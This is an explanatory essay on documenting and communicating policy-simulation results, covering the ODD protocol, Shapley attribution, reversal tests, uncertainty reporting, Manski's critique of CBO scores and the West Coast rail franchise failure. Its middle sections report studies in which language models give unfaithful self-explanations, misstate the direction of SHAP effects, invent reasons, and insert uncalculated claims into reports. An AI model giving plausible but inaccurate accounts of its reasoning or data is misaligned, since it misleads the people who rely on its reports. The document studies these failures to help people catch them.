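The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which ecologists first published in 2006, is a standard template for describing agent-based models. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) summarises its three parts. The overview covers the model's purpose, the things it represents and the variables that describe them. The design concepts include whether agents adapt or learn, and which patterns should emerge from their behaviour. The details are the starting conditions, the input data and the submodels, which are the equations or rules for each process.

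The overview of a levy model with simulated farmers might specify that each farmer buys fertiliser once a year. The design concepts would cover whether farmers copy their neighbours, and the details would include the demand equation and its elasticity of 0.4. A critic who believes that farmers need several years to adjust could then see that the model cannot represent this.

He calls ODD the most widely adopted standard for agent-based models, but also cites evidence that many published descriptions are incomplete and that ordinary prose leaves room for interpretation. Language models can help write these descriptions. *YuLan-OneSim* includes an AI agent that prompts the user for missing details and then writes an ODD description. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* warns that structures drafted by language models may reflect patterns in the training data more than the system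 under study.

ODD predates LLM agents, so it has no place to record how a program builds a prompt or turns the reply into an action. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) propose additional sections for this in *ODD+LLM*. To show why these matter, they rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents repeatedly choose one of two letters and score points when they match. The original prompt asked the language model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, and the agents settled on M in 7 of 20 runs. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead, the agents settled on M in all 20 runs, and about three times faster.

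The original paper states the instruction, but a reader could easily miss it. Changing five other choices made no detectable difference, though 20 runs can reveal only large effects. Downes and colleagues also used a different language model from the original, so the result shows how fragile their reconstruction was, and the original may be less fragile.

Downes and colleagues then reviewed 28 published LLM simulations to see whether a reader could reconstruct the main request to the language model without guessing. None specified it completely. The papers left 77 per cent of the details about building prompts and handling replies at least partly undetermined. Papers that drew policy conclusions scored an average of 0.72 out of 2 for this part of their documentation, compared with 1.00 for papers about social mechanisms, perhaps because the policy simulations tended to be more complicated.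 One person did all the scoring, and Downes and colleagues describe the 77 per cent figure as indicative.

ODD describes the model. Luo and colleagues would also require developers of LLM simulations to report who built the simulation, whom they consulted, why they considered its validation sufficient, and who should interpret the results.

Even a complete description may omit the reason for a parameter's value. A provenance record fills this gap by listing each number's source, date and unit, and every conversion between the source and the model. For the levy, the record would show the source of the income effect, and therefore whether it already includes farmers' higher bills. The conversions matter as much as the sources. A wrong exchange rate caused the error in the Uzbek GDP data in the *Nature* study on climate damage.

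### Attributing a change in the result

Suppose the ministry's first analysis of the levy estimates a loss of 240 jobs and the second estimates 576. Between the two, new research has changed the elasticity from −0.4 to −0.6 and the number of jobs lost for each 1 per cent fall in farm income from 100 to 160. The minister asks how much of the extra 336 job losses each change accounts for.

The obvious method is to change one input, run the model, then change the other. But the answer depends on which goes first:

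| Order of changes | Due to elasticity | Due to jobs effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity first | 120 | 216 | 336 |
| Jobs effect first | 192 | 144 | 336 |
| Average of the two | 156 | 180 | 336 |

Each change has a larger effect if the other has already been made. Alone, the change in the elasticity would add 120 jobs and the other change 144, but together they add 336, so 72 jobs appear only when both inputs change. If an analyst changes the inputs one at a time, all 72 are attributed to the second change. The elasticity therefore accounts for 36 per cent of the increase if it is changed first and 57 per cent if it is changed second, so an analyst could play down its effect by changing it first.

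The last row of the table contains the Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. They average each input's contribution over every possible order, which here splits the 72 jobs equally. For k inputs,

Shapley value of input i = (1 / k!) × sum over all k! orders of (result just after changing i − result just before)

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four properties that only this rule has in combination. The shares add up to the total change. Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and an input that never contributes gets nothing. If the ministry divides up the job losses in two regions separately, each input's regional shares add up to its national share.

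Banks have the same problem when their forecasts of loan losses change from one year to the next. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) explain that analysts often replace one input at a time in a fixed order. Mei and Lin work at JPMorgan Chase but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. They recommend Shapley values where feasible, but an exact calculation can require a run for every combination of old and new inputs. That is 2ᵏ runs for k inputs, or 1,024 runs for ten inputs and more than a million for 20.

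Grouping the inputs reduces the number of model runs. Mei and Lin's formula gives a maximum of 1,152 runs for 20 inputs in five groups of four. However, this method considers only orders in which the members of a group change together, so the shares can differ from the ordinary Shapley values. The analysts should choose the groups before they see the results. They also need every mixture of old and new inputs to make sense, but a new version of a model may not accept last year's data.

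Shapley values can also divide up the variance of results from a Monte Carlo simulation among the inputs. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that when inputs are independent, each input's share lies between its first-order and total Sobol indices. For the levy, the elasticity accounts for 24 per cent of the variance, the income effect for 42 per cent and the jobs effect for 34 per cent. These shares are easier to present than either set of Sobol indices because they add up to 100 per cent.

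### Switching a link off

Attribution to inputs doesn't show how an effect travels through the model. To trace the effect, analysts can disable one link and run the model again. In the levy model with feedback through crop prices, the loss is 192 jobs. If they hold crop prices fixed and leave everything else running, the loss is 240. The link through crop prices therefore reduces the simulated loss by 48 jobs.

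The same test can check an explanation of a result. In IFPRI's model of Kenya, a fall in cereal productivity hurt the urban poor most. The explanation given is that rural households that sell crops gained from higher food prices. If that is right, the rural advantage should shrink when analysts hold food prices fixed.

If there are several links, the effect of disabling one can depend on which others are still working, so the results can again depend on the order in which the links are disabled. The altered model may also describe an impossible economy, such as one where crop prices don't change with the size of the harvest. That is acceptable in a diagnostic test, but the ministry shouldn't present the result as a scenario.

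### What would reverse the recommendation

Suppose ministers will accept the levy only if it eliminates no more than 400 jobs. The central estimate is 240, and no single input, even at the top of its range, raises it above 400, so the recommendation looks safe.

It isn't. With an elasticity of −0.5, an income effect of 0.4 and 120 jobs per 1 per cent of income, the loss is

20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 120 = 480 jobs

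The result reaches 400 when each of the three inputs moves only about a third of the way from its central value to the top of its range. In the earlier Monte Carlo simulation, about 15 per cent of runs exceeded 400.

A reversal test is a deliberate search for combinations like this. Analysts define the result that would change the advice, find the smallest departures from the central values that produce it, and ask people who know the subject whether those departures are plausible. If the model is slow, they can search with an emulator and then confirm the result with the original model. They also need to define "smallest", because a change of 0.1 in the elasticity isn't directly comparable to a change of 20 in the jobs effect. One reasonable choice is to measure each change as a fraction of the input's range.

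The test should also cover changes to the model's structure and to the policy itself. If the analysts add the crop-price link to the case above, the loss falls from 480 to 384 jobs, and the levy becomes acceptable again. Deciding whether that link belongs in the model may therefore matter more than refining any of the three parameters. Without the link, a levy that raised the price of fertiliser by about 16.7 per cent instead of 20 would cut the loss to 400 jobs, which gives the minister an alternative to adopting or rejecting the original proposal.

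### Explanations of the wrong thing

Attribution describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. If family members do most of the work on real farms and would stay on through a bad year, far fewer than 576 jobs would be lost, but the Shapley values would still divide the increase into 156 and 180. Likewise, attributing the 19 per cent loss in the *Nature* study to its climate variables would have produced shares that added up to the full loss without revealing the faulty Uzbek data.

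An accurate explanation of an emulator may not be accurate for the model it approximates. Suppose the prices of natural gas and fertiliser rose and fell together in the training runs. An emulator could then predict fertiliser use well from the gas price alone. The correct explanation of its predictions would be the gas price, but in the original model farmers respond to the price of fertiliser, which the levy would change.

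Models trained for the same task can rely on different evidence. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared language models with LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method, on financial classification tasks. The two kinds of model agreed on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance. Analysts who use an emulator to explain a result should therefore repeat the key comparisons in the original model before reporting the explanation.

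### The reasons an LLM agent gives

An LLM agent's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) uses a common distinction between a *faithful* explanation, which reflects how the model decided, and a *plausible* one, which merely sounds reasonable.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested faithfulness by asking whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. A language model received a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and gave an answer with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

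gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, or roughly 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that its explanations contain some information about how the model decides.

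However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved, again choosing to kill the men.

However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing ways of measuring faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations, and notes that asking for an explanation can itself make a model perform worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what happened inside the model, but it matters less for the levy, because the ministry mainly wants to know whether the stated reason predicts behaviour. If simulated farmers say they cut back because of debt, analysts can remove the debt and repeat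 the simulation. If the farmers cut back just as much, the ministry should leave debt out of its explanation.

### Explanations written by AI

A language model can also write up the results of a simulation that it had no part in. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) considers this a comparatively low-risk use because the simulation produces the numbers, but warns that the text may describe causes that aren't in the simulation.

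The best evidence on how often this happens comes from outside policy simulation. Many machine-learning systems use SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Researchers have tested whether language models can accurately describe the resulting table.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines one such description of a loan applicant. The text said that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business venture all raised the risk of default, but according to the figures in the prompt, all three lowered it. Three of the four claims the researchers could check got the direction of the effect wrong, although the text read well and correctly identified the applicant as high-risk.

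That is a single case, but *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) finds a similar pattern on a larger scale. The two smallest models got the direction of an input's effect right only 71 to 76 per cent of the time. Across the models, 86 per cent of these errors presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Some errors reflected the model's expectations rather than the figures, such as the assumption that having no current account must count against a borrower. Others occurred when nothing in the prompt seemed to support the decision, so the model made up a reason.

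The same habit would serve ministers poorly. If the levy model predicts job losses mainly because of the jobs effect, a language model trained on many articles about struggling farmers might attribute the losses to farm debt, which the levy model doesn't include.

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) reports that even the best model it tested sometimes misdescribed a correct table when it wrote the text in a single attempt. The researchers had other AI agents check the text against the table and request corrections, but the checking agents marked some accurate texts as wrong.

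A person in the process doesn't always catch these errors. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025), a participant used an AI assistant to write a technical report for a simulated government. The assistant wrongly suggested that the meat supply had shown "significant fluctuations", and the participant left the sentence in. The assistant had no access to the graphs, so it would have had to calculate any fluctuations to identify them. The mistake was minor, but it shows how a claim not based on any calculation can get into official advice.

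For results as simple as the levy's, a fixed template avoids the problem. A program can insert 156 and 180 into a sentence that a person has written, with no risk of reversing their meaning. If a language model writes the text, the ministry should at least check every number, direction and ranking against the simulation's output, and delete any causal explanation that nobody has tested.

### Whether explanations improve judgement

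Even an accurate explanation may not help people decide when to trust a model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

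The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Further analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't improve accuracy.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations make people more confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more accurate but no more confident when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect on confidence, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether participants saw one of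 two kinds of explanation or none. Marusich and colleagues also found no substantial change in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

None of these experiments involved policy advice. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study made 20 quick decisions about unfamiliar cases and learned after each one whether they were right. A ministry's economists have more time and expertise but rarely get such feedback, so misplaced trust encouraged by an explanation could go uncorrected for years. Li and colleagues, who worked with the emergency planners on the evacuation simulation, also warn that people may overlook a simulation's errors as they come to trust it.

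These explanations supported a single answer. A reversal test instead shows people what to check before they accept the answer. That seems more likely to improve judgement, but none of the three experiments tested it. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier research, partly their own, in which showing people the AI's uncertainty improved their decisions.

### Readable models and complex ones

One response to these difficulties is to use a simpler model that needs less explaining. An official can check the levy's chain from price to jobs on a calculator and see which steps they disagree with. But a simple model may leave out whatever matters most. Three multiplications cannot represent a wet week in spring that washes nitrate into the rivers, or a rise in food prices that hurts poor urban households.

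Some computational economists say that agent-based models avoid this choice. Lee's *Could AI help assess housing need and deliver more social homes?* reports that Omar Guerrero of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, calls his housing models "explainable AI" because, unlike a black box model, they represent how each household responds to a policy. *Economic World Model* (2026) says that agent-based economics makes explicit how individual behaviour leads to outcomes across the whole economy. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) describes agent-based modelling as a long-standing tool for "generative explanation", which means explaining a social pattern by showing that particular rules of behaviour can produce it.

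*The spatial structure of housing affordability and the impact of public infrastructure* (2024), an example of this approach, estimates how London's Elizabeth Line railway would affect house prices. Simulated households bid for homes according to their income, wealth and preferences, and the quality of each home is

quality = φ × size / travel time to central London

where φ stands for everything else that makes the home attractive. To simulate the railway, the researchers shorten the travel times and run the model again. The rules are readable, and the paper lists a data source for every parameter except φ.

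This exception is large because the researchers adjust φ separately for each property until the simulated price is close to the target price, and their data cover 1.2 million properties. A close fit to prices is therefore weak evidence for the rules. The model also roughly reproduces the pattern of household incomes across areas, which is stronger evidence because the researchers did not fit the model to those incomes. They used a black box machine learning model to estimate the prices of homes that had not been sold.

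The researchers also used that machine-learning model to predict the railway's effect. It predicted price changes for individual properties about ten times as large as those in the agent-based model, but the difference in size disappeared in neighbourhood averages. They conclude that machine learning overestimates the effect because it leaves out people's behaviour. But they didn't compare either model's predictions with prices after the line opened, so they can't establish which was closer. Guerrero's other example is Zillow, an American property company that lost about $300 million after its algorithm overestimated house prices. This shows that wrong predictions can be expensive, but readable models can also make them.

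People may be unable to explain a model's result even when they can read its rules. The agent-based model predicted smaller price rises in central London than further out, and the researchers suggest this could be because the centre already has so much infrastructure. They wrote every rule in the model and still had to guess why it gave this result. They could test this guess by switching off parts of the model. When the agents are LLMs, even the rules are hidden, so the claim that agent-based models are explainable applies only to the surrounding program. One compromise is to have a language model write the rules in advance, so that people can read and change them before the simulation starts.

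The claim is therefore partly right. Analysts can inspect and switch off many parts of an agent-based model with written rules, which makes it easier to explain than a model that only predicts prices. But they still have to work out the explanation, and one that holds up in the model does not show whether real households behave that way.

For a decision like the levy, analysts should start with the simplest model that includes every mechanism the choice depends on. If that model is complex, the ministry can publish a small, readable one beside it. CovidSim's estimate of 510,000 deaths was easier to defend because a short calculation gives nearly the same figure. When the two models disagree, analysts should find out which mechanism causes the difference, since that may be the assumption ministers most need to know about.

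## Reporting results without false precision

An explanation of the levy will usually reach ministers as a sentence or two in a briefing. Here is a bad one, which adds an invented score to the numbers from earlier sections:

> The levy will cut fertiliser use by 8 per cent and eliminate 240.3 rural jobs (plus or minus 3), giving it an overall score of 71 out of 100.

A program that works exactly as designed could print every one of these numbers, but the sentence is still badly misleading.

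### What is wrong with the sentence

The most obvious fault in the figure of 240.3 jobs is the decimal. Each of the three parameters behind the figure is uncertain by a factor of three or more, so the evidence is too weak to distinguish 240 jobs from 250.

The figure of 8 per cent has a sensible number of digits but no range. The levy model's range is 4 to 12 per cent, and a minister who hears only the central figure can't tell that the levy might have half that effect.

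The "plus or minus 3" may be the most harmful part, because it seems to disclose the uncertainty but covers only the error in calculating the average. Nine in ten runs gave losses of 60 to 540 jobs, and even that range leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure.

The word "will" turns a conditional scenario into a forecast. People often make this change after the modellers have finished, which is why the NGFS had to remind users that its climate scenarios are not forecasts. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about a model of minimum alcohol prices in the UK. One academic complained that the policy's supporters in Scotland talked about the number of lives it would save in its first year without acknowledging the huge uncertainty. The academic didn't expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", only to mention that the number came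 from a model. Those responsible for communicating the model's findings were well aware of the risk of sounding too certain.

Finally, the score of 71 combines effects that have no common unit. If the levy scores 90 for its effect on rivers and 52 for its effect on jobs, equal weights give 71. Counting jobs three times as much as rivers gives about 62, and counting rivers three times as much as jobs gives about 81. No measurement can settle which weights are right, so somebody has to choose them, and the total doesn't show that choice.

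A sound version is longer:

> The ministry's central estimate is that a levy raising fertiliser prices by 20 per cent would cut farmers' fertiliser use by about 8 per cent (range 4 to 12) and lead to the loss of about 240 rural jobs. Nine in ten model runs gave a loss of between 60 and 540 jobs. This range does not include uncertainty about the model itself. For example, allowing for higher crop prices would lower the central estimate to about 190 jobs lost. The effect on rivers is reported separately because ministers should decide how to weigh it against jobs.

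If the ministry has room for only one sentence, it could write that the levy might eliminate between 60 and 540 rural jobs, according to a model that leaves out changes in crop prices. The range is more useful than the central figure if only one of them fits.

### Manski's criticism of official budget scores

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised policy analysts who sound surer than their evidence allows. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) starts from the point that conclusions depend on assumptions as well as data. With the same data, stronger assumptions give more exact but less credible conclusions. Analysts could publish results under several sets of assumptions, from weak to strong, but Manski thinks they usually choose the strong ones because the public and other researchers reward definite answers.

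His main example is the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how bills would affect the federal budget. These estimates are known as scores. *Broken Budgeting* (2026) describes revenue estimates as central to public debate and policymaking in Washington. In March 2010 the CBO estimated that President Obama's health-care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion between 2010 and 2019. In its 25-page letter, the CBO expressed no uncertainty about that figure. The New York Times reported it, along with a cost of $940 billion for the new insurance coverage, and questioned neither. If the coverage had cost 15 per cent more than expected and nothing else had changed, the entire saving would have disappeared.

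For the decade after 2019, the same letter gave only a "broad range" for the deficit reduction, between a quarter and a half of 1 per cent of GDP. The CBO's director explained that detailed projections so far ahead would not be meaningful, because people's health, their insurance and medical practice could all change. Manski replies that some of these things could change soon after the law passed, which means the projections for the first ten years were uncertain too, though perhaps less so.

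Manski argues that most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and he sees no reason to think policymakers are less capable. He is answering a common defence of reporting a single number, which is that decision-makers can't cope with ranges. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have told an economist who offered him one, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number," though Manski admits that the story may be apocryphal.

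A stronger defence of single-figure estimates is that a legislature's rules need one agreed number to work. Suppose a rule forbids any bill that increases the deficit, and the estimate for a bill runs from a saving of $10 billion to a cost of $30 billion. Supporters would cite the saving and opponents the cost, and nobody could say whether the bill complied. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, recalls a CBO staff member arguing similarly that scores have an official role in the federal accounts and that all accounting systems use single figures.

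Manski largely accepts this for accounting. The US government also needs a single population figure for each state to allocate seats in the House of Representatives, even though the census contains errors. But he points out that the CBO could put one number in the accounts and still publish a low and a high estimate beside it, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. This seems right, since the letter could have met the need for an agreed number and still given a range around the $138 billion.

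A single number also affects which options people consider. As Manski notes, anyone who treats the estimate as true has no reason to gather more information or to spread the risk across several policies. A ministry that treated the estimate of 240 jobs as fact would see no point in testing the levy in a few districts first.

Ranges based only on credible assumptions, as in Manski's approach, can be very wide. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) describes Manski's work with Francesca Molinari, which used weak assumptions to estimate the share of people infected by 24 April 2020. The estimate for New York was between 1.7 and 61.8 per cent. That may be all the data could establish, but officials could not have used it to tell whether the epidemic was just beginning or largely over. Publishing the wide range first, then a narrower one with the extra assumptions it needs,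 would give officials a more useful estimate and show them which assumptions it depends on.

### What the CBO publishes now

The CBO still gives a single figure in its cost estimates for bills, which generally reflects the middle of the distribution of the most likely outcomes (CBO, 2025). The same primer explains six common sources of uncertainty: vague legislation, poor data, people's behaviour, the budget projections used for comparison, the number of people eligible, and events that may or may not occur.

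One example is a bill to reimburse communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials. The CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or $18.4 million a year. Most would probably cost less than the average, but the worst could cost several times as much. The primer usefully explains why spending might be uneven, but it doesn't give a range for a bad year.

The primer, which Manski reviewed in an early draft, answers part of his criticism. Lawmakers can now read a plain account of why scores are uncertain, but they still can't tell from it how far off a particular score might be.

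### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Analysts may leave out ranges because they fear that readers will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, some people read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

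*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The test used an estimate that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for Covid-19, with a range of 10 to 34 per cent.

| Change in trust compared with giving the number alone | With a range | With a verbal warning |
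|---|---|---|
| **Four online experiments combined (standard deviations)** | | |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03* | −0.21 |
| **Twelve countries (points on a seven-point scale)** | | |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the source | −0.06* | −0.12 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Ranges therefore reduce trust only slightly, and less than vague warnings do. A field experiment with 1,531 participants on the BBC News website supports the finding about ranges. Participants who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 considered the figure less certain than did those who saw no range, but trusted it about as much.

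These results concern facts about the present, whereas a policy simulation is about the future. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues showed 2,309 people in the UK either current Covid-19 deaths or a projection for the coming week (591 a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Giving a range had no significant effect on trust in either case, but it also had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, so many may have ignored it. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which giving projected Covid-19 deaths as a range reduced trust in scientists.

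Honesty about uncertainty also didn't increase trust in any of the two research groups' experiments, although Saltelli claims in *Five lessons to improve how models serve society* that it strengthens public trust. The better argument for publishing ranges is that people need them to make decisions.

There is much less evidence on whether ranges improve those decisions. The participants in these experiments were members of the public, not ministers or officials, and none were asked to choose a policy. In some earlier research, people made better decisions when they saw an AI system's uncertainty, but those decisions were about individual cases.

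In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, adding "estimated" or "around" to a number didn't make people see it as more uncertain, so "an estimated 240 jobs" is hardly better than "240 jobs". Halving or doubling the width of the range, which they tried in one of the online experiments, also made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. A ministry should therefore explain what its range means for the decision. If ministers will accept a loss of no more than 400 jobs, it should tell them in the briefing that about 15 per cent of the runs exceeded that limit.

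The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* similarly tells staff never to turn a numerical probability into a word such as "likely". It recommends phrases like "90% certain" for expert judgements, to distinguish them from measured frequencies. The levy's "nine in ten runs" describes only what the model did, and is neither an expert judgement nor a real-world frequency. The ministry shouldn't convert it into 90 per cent certainty unless its experts also believe that the model is sound.

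### Looking for an option that holds up

Even when results are better worded, ministers still have to decide what to do. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* warns that a long list of uncertainties may not help them, and suggests that scientists identify the uncertainties that matter to the decision and any options that are robust to them.

In robust decision making, analysts list the options, generate many possible futures by varying the uncertain inputs, and run the model for every option in every future. They then look for the conditions in which each option does badly, and ask whether changing the option would help. They aim to find an option that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in the future that seems most likely.

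An invented example has three options and three futures, which differ in how strongly farmers respond. The numbers are net benefits, so someone has already put a value on rivers and jobs.

| Option | Strong response | Middle | Weak response | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 80 | 50 | −20 | 50 |
| Riverside planting | 50 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

A briefing that showed only the middle case would recommend the levy, which gives 50 against planting's 40. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. If the response is weak, planting gives 30 and the levy gives −20, so the levy's regret is 50. Planting's largest regret is 30, in the strong case, where it gives 50 and the levy gives 80. The minimax-regret rule selects the option with the smallest largest regret, which is planting. *Producing Policy Recommendations*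 (2026) interprets an option's largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay.

Combining options can reduce the largest regret further. If the ministry used the levy in 37.5 per cent of districts and planting in the rest, and benefits were proportional to those shares, the largest regret would fall to about 19. Manski recommends spreading policies this way and changing the shares as evidence comes in, because the districts also serve as an experiment. But benefits may not be proportional if farmers can buy fertiliser in the next district.

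### What the regret rule ignores

The rule takes no account of probability. The weak response determines the levy's score whether its chance is one in three or one in a thousand. The score also depends on which futures are on the list. Dominitz and Manski (2026) point out in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that decision theory doesn't specify which futures to include, and that in its standard form any future left out has no influence. If nobody had thought of a weak response, the levy's regret would have been zero.

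Their remedy is to weight each future between 0 and 1 by how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1. If the strong and middle responses have a weight of 1, the levy becomes the better choice once the weight on a weak response drops below 0.6. The weights make the list less rigid, but choosing them requires judgement, and a ministry that reported a weight of 0.59 would be introducing false precision again.

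The choice between two policies can also depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a strict limit on nitrogen with net benefits of 110, 0 and −60. Its largest regret is 90, so the rule rejects it. But its net benefit of 110 in the strong case raises planting's largest regret from 30 to 60, while the levy's stays at 50, so the levy now wins although nothing about the levy or planting has changed. Dominitz and Manski care more about results in practice than about consistency across hypothetical choices, but a minister could fairly ask why a rejected proposal should decide between the other two. Analysts should at least check whether adding or removing an option changes the advice.

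Expected value, which multiplies each result by its probability and adds up the products, is usually the better rule when there is good evidence for the probabilities. It works especially well when a government makes many similar decisions, such as choosing among hundreds of small river projects, because good luck on some tends to offset bad luck on others. A single national levy has no other projects to offset a bad result, so a government might reasonably give up some expected benefit to avoid a serious loss.

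The two approaches can be combined. If all three futures are equally likely, planting has an expected value of 40 and the levy about 37. If the strong and middle responses are equally likely, the levy has the higher expected value when the chance of a weak response is below about 29 per cent. The ministry may not be able to estimate that chance exactly, but to compare expected values it only needs enough evidence to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

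## Human oversight of model-based advice

Anyone choosing between the levy and riverside planting has to judge how farmers will respond and how far to trust the model. A ministry can have many people check the model first, but they may all miss a mistake in how it is used. In 2012 the UK's Department for Transport had several committees and outside advisers working on one rail contract, and none of them noticed that officials were misreading a model's output.

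### The West Coast rail franchise

In January 2012 the department invited bids to run trains on the West Coast main line for more than 13 years. The winner would be a new company with little money of its own, so a recession could bankrupt it and end the contract early. To reduce that risk, the department could require the company's owners to promise it a loan. The department used a model, which involved no AI, to decide the size of the loan. The model ran each bid through 500 economic scenarios and counted those in which the company failed. Under the published method, officials would raise the loan until the failure rate was acceptable. They had set the limit at 4.4 per cent, or 22 of the 500 scenarios.

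Analysts had built the model for a different job, calibrating a clause that adjusted the company's payments when GDP rose or fell. It gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as ordinary cash amounts. With inflation at 3 per cent, £100 million in 2010 prices becomes about £156 million after 15 years. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that this mistake alone made the loans look nearly 50 per cent too small.

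The model also assumed an elasticity of about 1.4, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in GDP would cut revenue by about 1.4 per cent, but the department had told bidders that it would use 1.8 when adjusting their revenue forecasts for risk. Using 1.8 in the model would have made some of the loans two to three times as large as those the department requested. The inquiry's consultants estimated that the failure rate could be about 30 per cent with the loans the department requested. An internal paper, probably from January 2012, had already warned that a higher elasticity would require loans that bidders were unlikely to be able to provide.

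### How the errors passed review

Witnesses told the inquiry that colleagues had reviewed the model, but Laidlaw found no document describing such a review and no record of a model audit. The analysts who built it appear to have believed they were not responsible for checking whether the results made sense. In November 2011 the department also held a "hostile review" to find weaknesses in the franchise plans, but there is no evidence that the reviewers considered the loans.

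On 27 June 2012 a committee of senior officials abandoned the published method. It set loans of £190 million for the bidder First and £40 million for its rival Virgin, based on its own view of how much capital each bid needed. The paper for the meeting had blank columns for the risk adjustments, and the figures arrived only just before the meeting. Members thought they were entitled to use discretion, although the committee's terms of reference gave it the job of providing assurance about the process. Internal auditors had reviewed the committee that May and June and found its controls well established and effective.

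The committee replaced a faulty number with another that had even less analysis behind it. This override shows only that humans were involved, though people sometimes treat an override as proof that humans are in charge.

The papers for the next committee, and later for the minister, wrongly stated that the loan kept the risk of default at 4.4 per cent. The department's external lawyers had raised concerns about the process with the project's leader and with internal lawyers, but the concerns did not reach anyone more senior. Virgin sent the department a consultant's report criticising its risk analysis, but a deputy director reviewed the report and advised that it raised no significant new issues. On 15 August the department announced that First would get the contract.

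The department found the mistakes while preparing for the legal challenge that followed, and cancelled the competition on 3 October. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, first expected the cost to exceed £9 million, but Public Finance's *West Coast rail deal errors ‘to cost taxpayers £50m’* explains that this figure left out compensation to bidders. According to the UK Parliament's *Reform of the rail franchising programme inquiry*, the cost to taxpayers was at least £50 million, and the department paused three more competitions.

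Laidlaw sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid, so he was not a complete outsider. He left open whether First would have won without the errors. But he criticised the department, describing unclear responsibilities, a heavy loss of experienced staff, and a project team under pressure to finish on time. The UK Parliament's *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published* puts some of the blame on ministers, for approving a complex policy while overseeing large cuts to the department's resources.

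### The Macpherson review

Nicholas Macpherson, the head of the Treasury, reviewed how the whole of government checked its models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) explicitly covers policy simulation and six other uses of models, such as forecasting and procurement. Its most important recommendation is that each model should have one named senior owner.

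The owner has to confirm that the checks were appropriate, that users understand the model's risks, limits and main assumptions, and that they are using the results properly. An owner who can't confirm this should not allow the model to be used until someone fixes the problem. Whenever someone wants to use the model for a new purpose, the owner also has to confirm that it is suitable, a rule that would have applied to the rail model.

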